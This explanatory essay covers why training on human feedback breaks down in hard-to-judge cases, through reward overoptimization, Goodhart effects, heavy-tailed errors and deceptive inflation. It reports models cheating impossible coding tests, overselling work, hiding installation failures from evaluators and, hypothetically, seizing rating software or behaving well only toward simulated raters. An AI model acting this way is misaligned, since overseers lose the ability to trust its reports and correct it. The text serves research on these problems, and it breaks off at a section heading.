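# Why human feedback fails for powerful optimising agents in cases that are hard to judge

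## What does it mean to train an agent on human approval, and which cases are subtle?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People rate or compare things the system has done, and training pushes it towards behaviour they judge to be better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for finetuning the leading language models. The method depends on people being able to tell good results from bad ones. They can do this for many tasks, but not for some important ones, such as judging whether a recommender system is slowly changing what its users believe.

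An agent here is an AI system that searches for, or is trained towards, the behaviour that scores highest on some measure. An evaluator is a person whose judgement provides that measure.

### From judgement to behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Its agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games. An agent starts by moving mostly at random. The software shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores instead of direct human judgements, while the reward model keeps learning from new comparisons. People judge less than 1% of what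 the agent does.

The link between scores and choices is a standard formula for paired comparisons, close kin to chess ratings. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices fit people's real choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer 10% of the comparisons at random, so even when one clip is far better, they expect people to choose the worse clip 5% of the time.

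Researchers train agents on human approval mostly because judging a behaviour is often easier than specifying it or doing it. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post about the same work, gives the example of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The training needed about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip. Demonstrating the movement would have been harder still, since a person does not have the robot's joints.

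Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives handwritten signatures as an exception to the rule, because signing your name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. He cares about whether judging is easier than doing for the tasks that matter, and he claims that it is for academic research, including research on making AI systems do what people intend. Others dispute this.

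### An easy case

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of dates, and the evaluator runs twenty tests that she wrote beforehand. This feedback is about as good as possible, because she can tell within a second, and without special skill, whether the function passed, and her colleagues would read the result the same way.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school mathematics problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so that a program could mark them by exact match. The reasoning is much harder to mark. When human raters checked the reasoning behind one model's correct answers, they found at least one wrong step in an average of roughly 20% of the solutions. The figure falls to 8% if both raters have to agree on the error and rises to 32% if one rater is enough.

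Program tests also have limits, and they must stay out of the agent's reach. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Code can also pass its tests without being good. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the change, which again relies on human judgement.

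### The news recommender

Approval is the score the evaluator gives a behaviour. True value is how good the behaviour is by the standard she would apply with full information, skill and time. In the easy case the two nearly match. RLHF trains on approval, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a model can exploit the difference between what people rate highly and what is good.

Suppose a news site uses a recommender to pick each visitor's next article, and the recommender earns a point for every click. Once a week, an editor reviews a sample of its suggestions and marks each one acceptable or not. In the sample, one visitor was shown an angry column about parking fines and another a piece on a politician's expenses. Nothing in it is false or inappropriate, so the editor approves all of it. Over eight months, though, the share of angry columns rises. Readers who like them visit more often,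 and the rest gradually stop coming.

Click figures may well improve in the meantime. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can get better at predicting clicks either by predicting its existing readers better or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. In their example, an outlet's inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates, which may register as better performance. This is a user-base shift, a change in who uses the system. The system can also cause a preference shift, a change in what a given user wants or believes. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before.

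Neither kind of change is necessarily bad. People also change their minds when someone gives them a good argument, and nobody wants a recommender that prevents this.

The editor judged each article correctly, but her marks add up to the wrong verdict on the whole. Uesato and colleagues point out that decisions which look innocuous can have large effects in aggregate, and they ask how anyone would determine whether a system influences its users' preferences. Measuring a readership is hard in itself. Even if the editor had the full record of all eight months, she might not know what to write on the form, because she would still have to decide whether stronger political views make a readership worse, and by whose standard.

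A case is subtle when people systematically misjudge the result or have no agreed standard for judging it, and both are true of the recommender.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks

A case can be difficult without being subtle. Proving a theorem can take years, yet experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call tasks like this crisp, meaning that success can be verified. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could define what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it, and human feedback works well on such tasks.

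Training an agent on human approval is a problem for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Belief in it was widespread until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 dislodged it. A poll of physicists in 1880 would presumably have returned a confident wrong answer. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but an agent trained on the poll would have learned to say that the aether exists.

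*Benchmarking Real Work* gives two reasons a task can be fuzzy, which fit the two halves of the definition above. The goal can be unclear, or success can be hard to check even when everyone knows the goal. The editor who can't say which readership is better has the first problem, and the physicists of 1880 had the second.

Leike claims that judging research is easier than doing it. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI safety research involves many judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Both could be right about different parts of the work, since checking an experiment's code is more clear-cut than deciding what the experiment implies. Some informal evidence suggests that this distinction already matters. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models oversell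 their work and leave out problems, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measured rate, but it is what one would expect if training rewards whatever passes inspection.

### Five reasons why a reward is hard to write

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world subtle when it is hard for a designer to specify a reward for it, and they distinguish five reasons why this can be hard.

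1. It may be *not ordered*. Perhaps no defensible ranking of the possible outcomes exists, or writing one down would itself be unethical. Users' political views are the obvious case.
2. It may be *vague*. A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. Most editors would prefer well-informed readers to badly informed ones, and few could turn that into a formula.
3. It may be *unenforceable*. If the agent can alter the physical machinery that computes its reward, a penalty for altering it is worth little, because the altered machinery may no longer apply the penalty.
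4. It may be *illegal*. A fund could easily reward a trading agent for moving the market price of an asset it holds, and this may be market manipulation.
5. It may be *structural*. Designers sometimes leave a consequence out on purpose, because another part of a larger system depends on it. Judges likewise may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

RLHF addresses the second reason. It lets people who can recognise a good result train an agent without describing one, as with the backflip. It does little for the other four. If no defensible ranking of outcomes exists, people asked to compare them will still give marks, and the reward model will fit those marks.

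This sense of "subtle" is wider than the one defined above, since in the last three cases people may know what a good outcome looks like. The two senses overlap in the first reason, and in the second whenever the judgement that people can't articulate is also wrong.

Leaving a hard-to-judge variable out of the reward doesn't help either. The recommender's score doesn't include users' political opinions, but those opinions affect clicks, so the agent can score higher by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate when it is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their main example is users' preferences.

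### What the evaluator lacks

When an evaluator's approval is mistaken, she may lack any of five things, and the remedy depends on which she lacks.

Evaluators can lack the facts they need to judge well. The editor sees suggestions, but her sample leaves out readers who have left. Evaluators can also lack skill. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed security holes that an AI coding assistant had introduced, even though they could see the code. Evaluators can be short of time, too. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which is enough to judge a robot's gait but far too little for a long report. Evaluators who are paid a fixed sum per item also have a reason to hurry.

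An agreed standard can be missing even when the evaluator has all of these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the mild example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. The readership question is the same problem with higher stakes. The fifth thing is independence from the agent. The recommender's clicks come from people whose tastes it may have been changing. Krueger and colleagues note that this can arise wherever human feedback enters training, since an agent can please people by making them easier to please.

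More money gives evaluators more time, and better logging lets them see some of what they were missing, so Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes and partial observation as tractable within RLHF. They class people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks, and the fact that people can be misled, as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. It still seems about right for the editor, who could use a bigger budget to find out who left but still wouldn't know whom the site should have kept.

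### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Evaluators have always made mistakes, and RLHF has coped. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are two kinds of mistake. Write the approval that evaluator $i$ gives to an output $x$ as

$$A_i(x) = V(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $V$ is the true value, $\varepsilon_i$ is that evaluator's own random slip, and $b$ is an error that all the evaluators share. Average over $n$ independent evaluators and the random part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shared part stays exactly where it was.

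If 101 people vote independently between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the worse answer is more persuasive and that chance drops to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding evaluators pushes both figures closer to 100%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models tolerated many random labels. With 25% of the labels random, a model scored 0.80 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, which was still competitive with training on clean labels. With 50% random, it scored 0.76. It dropped to 0.53, near the 0.50 of pure guessing, only when all the labels were random. The experiments also found little harm from "systematic shift", but that meant labels with a calibration error, which is much milder than a shared false belief about which answer is better.

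Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could tilt many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that the tilt would survive aggregation even if every rater worked alone. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it happens. But aggregation doesn't remove a shared tilt, whatever its source. A more familiar source is an answer that is fluent and confident but wrong. Training makes the problem worse by steering agents towards the outputs where such errors win approval.

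If the news site hired a hundred editors to mark the same weekly sample, their average would be very precise, but it would still leave out the departing readers, just as one editor's marks did. Where people have no agreed standard, the equation doesn't apply, because there is no $V$ to measure the marks' error against. The average then measures how many of the editors like a given kind of readership, and it changes when the site hires different editors.

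## Why does the same evaluator become less reliable as the agent optimises harder?

Hiring more editors doesn't reduce the error they share. Giving the recommender more options makes things worse, because it tends to choose one that the editors overrate. This happens even if the editors judge exactly as they did before.

For a single output, write approval as

$$A = V + E$$

where $V$ is the true value, as before, and $E$ combines the shared error with the random slips. Suppose the evaluator is right on average, so that $E$ averages zero over everything the agent might produce. The agent now produces $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval, which researchers call best-of-$n$ sampling. An output can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and most winners have a bit of both. So the winners are overrated on average, although outputs in general are not.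 With more outputs to choose from, the winning approval goes up, and the error inside it usually goes up too. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the thing was worth.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to picking the best of $n$, because it makes highly rated outputs more likely at each step. The evaluator would still give any particular output the same mark, but she is less reliable on the outputs the agent now shows her than on the ones it showed her earlier.

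### Two evaluators

How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. The two evaluators below are illustrations, not measurements.

The first evaluator is noisy. $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, so $A$ has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning approval at about 4.6. Half of that is value and half is error. An agent that could select on $V$ directly would have reached 3.2 instead of 2.3, so the noise costs it nearly a third of the possible gain. But $V$ still rises with every increase in $n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. If both averages are zero, the average value of outputs with approval $a$ is

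$$\overline{V}(a) = a \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Even if the error has nine times the variance of the value, a tenth of each extra point of approval is real.

The other evaluator judges 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right, but the remaining one is wrong and so persuasive that she prefers it to every right one. A persuasive output therefore wins whenever the $n$ samples include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. We assume that the values of the right outputs follow the same normal distribution as before, and that a persuasive output is worth 0, no better than an output picked at random.

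| Samples | Noisy evaluator: approval of the winner | Noisy evaluator: value of the winner | Almost perfect evaluator: chance that the winner is wrong | Almost perfect evaluator: average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

At 100 samples, the almost perfect evaluator is the better choice. At 1,000 she is clearly worse, and at 10,000 the search achieves nothing. An audit would probably have missed the problem, because 50 randomly chosen outputs have a 95% chance of containing no persuasive error.

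For the news site, the persuasive output might be a feed that looks lively and well written to the editor but drives other readers away. A recommender will rarely find such a feed if it compares ten candidates, but it nearly always will if it compares ten thousand.

People usually put all of this under Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several different effects, which Gao and colleagues separate using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart is selecting on noise, as with the noisy evaluator. In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure stops tracking value once the agent leaves the range of cases in which people checked it. *Causal* Goodhart involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. *Adversarial*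 Goodhart requires an agent that actively manipulates the measure, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

### Heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail if very large errors, though rare, thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution has a light tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how much hangs on this. Take $V$ and $E$ to be independent, and look only at outputs whose approval exceeds some threshold. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of those outputs grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, the average value sinks back to that of an unselected output. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.)

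Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, while value follows a standard normal distribution. An error above 41 is then only 7% rarer than an error above 40, whereas a value above 2 is seven times rarer than a value above 1. An agent that already has a high score can therefore gain another point far more easily through more error than through more value.

The usual precaution in RLHF is to penalise the agent for moving away from the model it started as. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

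$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the starting model's probability of producing output $x$ and $P(x)$ is the trained agent's. The unit is the nat. Best-of-$n$ sampling moves the agent $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can't be relied on when the error has a heavy tail. For any average score, however high, and any divergence, however small, some agent achieves that score within that divergence by occasionally producing an extremely overrated output. With the $1/x^3$ tail, the starting model makes errors above 1,000 one time in a billion. An agent that makes them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average approval and diverges from the starting model by only about 0.15 nats. If it instead makes errors above a million one time in 100,000, it gains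 the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so their value hasn't improved. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training would arrive at one depends on the training dynamics.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for strings that Starling overrates, but found little. An agent that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats, which is further than best-of-60,000 would move it, and gained roughly 0.02 points.

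This is decent evidence about two reward models. It is weaker evidence about future sources of reward, since heavy tails are common in the world (financial returns have them). Capping the reward removes the tail, but a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A light tail also isn't enough for safety. A thumbs-up form can't have a heavy tail, because each thumbs-up has a fixed value, yet the almost perfect evaluator could do all her damage using such a form.

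### Measured curves

Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they optimised a language model against the smaller models and used the gold model to score the results. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

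The curves turned out to be regular. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation pays at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. In the best-of-$n$ case the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the agent is back where it began. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

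Larger reward models lowered $\beta$. Training them on more comparisons generally helped too, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered little. When Gao and colleagues replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. In these experiments, then, "optimising harder" meant moving further from the initial model rather than using a bigger one. They tried only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold once agents are capable of adversarial strategies.

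Independent normal noise can't produce the fall in the gold score, because the formula for the noisy evaluator gives a score that only rises. Heavy tails don't look like a good explanation either, if other reward models resemble the ones that Kwa and colleagues tested. They think the most likely explanation is that error and value are linked, so that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse.

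Kwa and colleagues give a small example of how much such a link matters. Value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator judges outputs perfectly if their value is above 1 or below −1. For the middling outputs in between, her errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Her errors therefore have light tails and no bias at any level of value. Suppose the agent searches for an output that she rates at least 6. Only about one output in a billion has a true value that high, but an output with a value of 1 needs an error of just 5, which happens about once in 160 such outputs. Almost all the outputs that pass are therefore middling, and a stricter threshold doesn't change this. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of these outputs tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The arithmetic seems to give 1, since the better middling outputs need smaller errors to pass,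 but in either case further search eventually stops improving the average value.

Later work has found the same humped curve in methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model for the agent to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of trained judges, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

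Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further an agent can safely go when its reward model has learned from more comparisons. They proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes data a weak lever. If the comparisons cover 1,000 relevant answers, the gain is at most 3.7 standard deviations, and doubling that ceiling would take a trillion relevant answers. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of movement.

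The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse (0.803). Growth was still slow after added noise flipped about a third of the labels.

In all these experiments, a model's judgements stand in for the truth. The experiments therefore measure how far a trained agent drifts from its labeller's judgements, but not how far those judgements are from true value. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Both gaps affect an agent trained by RLHF, and more labels shrink only the gap between the reward model and its labeller.

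### The dispute over biased ratings

People disagree about how bad this can get. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that people's ratings contain regular, predictable errors, and that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debated this claim in a forum discussion, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asked why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than slightly worse.

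Wentworth replied that an approximation would be fine if it were roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. His everyday example is a day at a theme park, which he remembers mostly for the rides although he spent 95% of it in queues.

A simple bound supports his "everywhere". If no output has an error larger than $\delta$ in either direction, the output with the highest approval is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one available, because its approval overstates its value by at most $\delta$ and the best output's approval understates its value by at most $\delta$. This holds for any amount of search and requires no assumption about tails or independence. A small *average* error gives no such guarantee. If the almost perfect evaluator overrates her one bad output in a thousand by 10 points, her average error is still only 0.01.

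Wentworth goes further and expects training to produce an agent that pursues high ratings, because such an agent scores higher whenever ratings differ from what people really want during training. Once deployed, it might get high ratings by taking over the software that records them. Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour, and that simple lessons learned early, such as not hurting people, might survive. Wentworth answers that an agent with a good model of its own training could tell simulated raters from the real ones whose marks count, and behave well only towards the simulated ones. Tyre understands the argument but is still not convinced.

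The modest version of Wentworth's case assumes that some outputs are both bad and rated above the good ones, and that the agent's search can reach them. The lethal version also assumes that the agent plans, that it aims at the ratings themselves rather than at the habits that ratings reinforced, and that it is too powerful for anyone to correct afterwards. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy that gives his case some support. In its model, an agent that selects among a very large number of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

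Defenders of human feedback have three main replies, and the most practical is to keep collecting feedback on what the agent currently does. If an agent discovers that its reward model likes padding, evaluators will soon see padded answers, mark them down, and train the next reward model accordingly. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If the total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score becomes

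$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This formula implies that the peak is $k$ times further out and $k$ times higher. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues had to assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Still, it is a large improvement for a simple change.

Fresh feedback corrects a mistake only if the evaluator recognises it when she sees it. If she doesn't, the extra rounds can do harm. Tyre himself pointed out that feedback discourages the misrepresentations evaluators catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so over time the agent specialises in the kind they miss. The editor will approve the divisive feed every week, even though she reviews a new sample each time. The reply also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. If the first serious failure disables the feedback process, no later round can correct it.

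Another defence is to limit how far training moves the agent. Language models learn most of what they can do from human text, so the starting model is already fairly sensible and a small push may be enough. This helps most against errors that the starting model rarely makes, but the protection grows slowly as errors get rarer. To make a particular persuasive error half the time, an agent must move about 2.8 nats from the starting model if that model makes the error one time in a thousand, and about 9.7 nats if it makes the error one time in a billion. An error a million times rarer is therefore only three and a half times as far away. The defence also depends on the evaluator's errors not having heavy tails, and on someone knowing where to stop.

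The remaining reply is that the evaluator's errors are small. By the $2\delta$ argument, this is a complete answer if the errors are small for every output the agent can reach. Tyre suggested that enough examples, perhaps a trillion, could specify a concept such as happiness on every dimension that matters, leaving nothing important for an optimiser to distort. This would correct errors caused by gaps in the data, but not mistakes shared by the people labelling the examples, because additional labels would contain the same mistakes.

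People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. One commenter on the discussion found the optimistic arguments sensible for something like ChatGPT, which mostly imitates people and gets feedback on individual actions, but unconvincing for systems that discover and use new information by themselves. Another objected to writing approval as value plus error ($A = V + E$), because this suggests that every score contains some true value, when scores and true value may be unrelated outside familiar cases. This objection seems right about the assumption that error is independent of value. The equation is true by definition, but if $E$ is just whatever is left after subtracting $V$ from $A$, nothing guarantees that it behaves like noise.

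For ordinary tasks, defenders of human feedback currently have the stronger argument. The measured curves of true value bend gently and predictably, and new labels let the agent optimise further before true value peaks. Subtle cases remove most of that advantage because the evaluator misjudges the outputs she is supposed to correct. Limiting how far the agent can move from its starting behaviour still helps, since the limit works even when she misses errors. But whoever sets it has to know roughly where true value peaks, and approval can't show them because it keeps rising past that point.

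## What does training reward when the evaluator cannot see everything?

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments with human feedback, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding it (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*). More time or better pay wouldn't have helped them much, since a hand holding the ball and a hand in front of it looked alike from that camera angle.

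The previous section assumed that some bad outputs win approval. Knowing what the evaluator cannot see helps predict which ones. If a good result and a bad one look the same to the evaluator, they get the same score, and the agent will choose the bad one whenever it is easier to achieve.

### A model of the evaluator's belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, took the standard theory of RLHF and changed one assumption. Call everything that happens while the agent works a history, $s$. In the standard theory the evaluator sees all of $s$. In theirs she sees only $O(s)$, which might be a video or a log file. She then forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability she gives to each history $s'$ that could explain what she saw, and approves of the behaviour according to its expected value under that belief:

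$$A(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, V(s')$$

Her choices between behaviours follow the paired-comparison formula from the first section, with $A$ as the score. Ordinary RLHF fits a reward to her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore recovers $A$, up to a constant that doesn't affect training, and the agent learns whatever behaviour looks best on average. The same holds for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

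This evaluator is more sensible than most people. She knows that she is missing something, weighs the possible explanations, and always cares about the same things. Lang and colleagues therefore call this model of the evaluator optimistic, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive.

The error $E = A - V$ has two parts. The overestimation error, $E^+ = \max(0, A - V)$, is how much better a history looks than it is, and the underestimation error, $E^- = \max(0, V - A)$, is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues average both over the histories an agent produces and compare the agent with the best one, which has the highest average true value. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average approval are both higher than the best agent's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average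 true value are both lower than the best agent's.

Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave household examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Daniel Filan. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is carrying his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. This gives them a more accurate picture of his effort, but the cleaning takes longer and he keeps walking past the television they are trying to watch.

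The paper's main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. It compares an agent that maximises approval but not true value with one that maximises true value but not approval. Relative to the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any agent, average approval minus average true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error, $\overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$. The approval-maximising agent has higher approval and lower true value than the best agent, so this difference is larger for the approval-maximising agent. It must therefore have higher overestimation error, lower underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation error combined with higher approval is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation error combined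 with lower true value is overjustification.

The theorem does little more than classify the damage that results if maximising approval reduces true value. It doesn't establish how much value is lost or how often the problem arises. It is useful in practice as a reminder to look for overjustification as well as deception, since most of the earlier worry was about deception.

"Deceptive" here implies no intention. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the agent, because an agent can learn by trial and error that hiding things wins approval, without any idea of what the evaluator believes. The definition compares an agent with the best agent so that it doesn't count as deceptive merely because some other agent could have told people more. For example, nobody would call an agent deceptive for standing still when another could read you the names on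 page 79 of the phone book. Filan pointed out that the best agent might happen to keep people very well informed, in ways that no trained agent could manage, and an ordinary agent would then count as deceptive for falling short. Emmons said he and his co-authors had considered letting people choose a more realistic comparison, but decided that this made the definition too easy to misuse. He also thought the theorem would fail without the best agent as the reference.

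### The software installer

The paper's first example is an agent that installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. The following numbers are a simplified illustration. A visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2, and an untouched system 0. A silent log could mean that the agent left the system alone or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 probability of a hidden failure, she gives the silent log

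$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-2) = -0.6$$

This beats the −1 for an honest error message, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures, although she considers a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one. Hiding scores worse than honesty once her suspicion exceeds 0.5. In the paper's version, a visible failure loses 5 points and hiding it loses a further $r$, so hiding scores better as long as her suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. This threshold rises as $r$ falls, so she has to be more suspicious to prevent hiding if she minds it less. With $r = 1$, she would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent had hidden a failure before honesty scored better.

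Suspicion can also train the wrong behaviour. At a suspicion of 0.6, the silent log gets −1.2, so an agent that rightly left the system alone is rated below one that tried and visibly failed. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has already installed some drivers, worth 1 point, and can go on to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, for another 10 points if it succeeds. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop at the drivers. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure (and $r = 1$), stopping gets an approval of −4.4, while trying openly gets −2.5 on average. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, because the evaluator would probably take a silent log as a hidden failure.

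The second example in the paper concerns NumPy, a Python library. Its installer normally reports only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no installation. The agent can ask for a long log that proves its success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. In the table below, success is worth 5 points, a visible failure is worth −1, and the long log subtracts 1 point. Half of all attempts succeed. The distrustful evaluator puts the chance that silence means success at 10%, and the trusting evaluator puts it at 90%.

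| What the agent does | True value | Approval from the distrustful evaluator | Approval from the trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the ordinary log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The distrustful evaluator ends up with an agent that pays half a point, on average, to prove that it did the work. The trusting evaluator ends up with an agent that does nothing and gets the credit. Neither gets the ordinary installation, although it is best, and no level of trust in between would produce it. Quiet success and skipping the job look identical to her, and skipping carries no risk of an error message. (By the formal definition, the agent that skips the job also shows overjustification, since it leaves no good work for her to underrate. The label doesn't fit such cases very well.)

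Filan suggested that some overjustification might be welcome if you are worried about what your agent is doing. This seems right. The long log is purely a drawback only because the example treats it that way, and someone still deciding whether to trust the agent might gladly give up half a point for the evidence.

The news editor has the same difficulty as the person reading the log. Her weekly sample looks much the same whether moderate readers are content or have left, so her marks depend on what she assumes about readers she can't see. If she assumes they are still there, a recommender that drives them away can get full marks. If she distrusts the recommender, it might learn to put a long justification under every article, which reassures her but annoys the readers.

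### Correcting for what she believes

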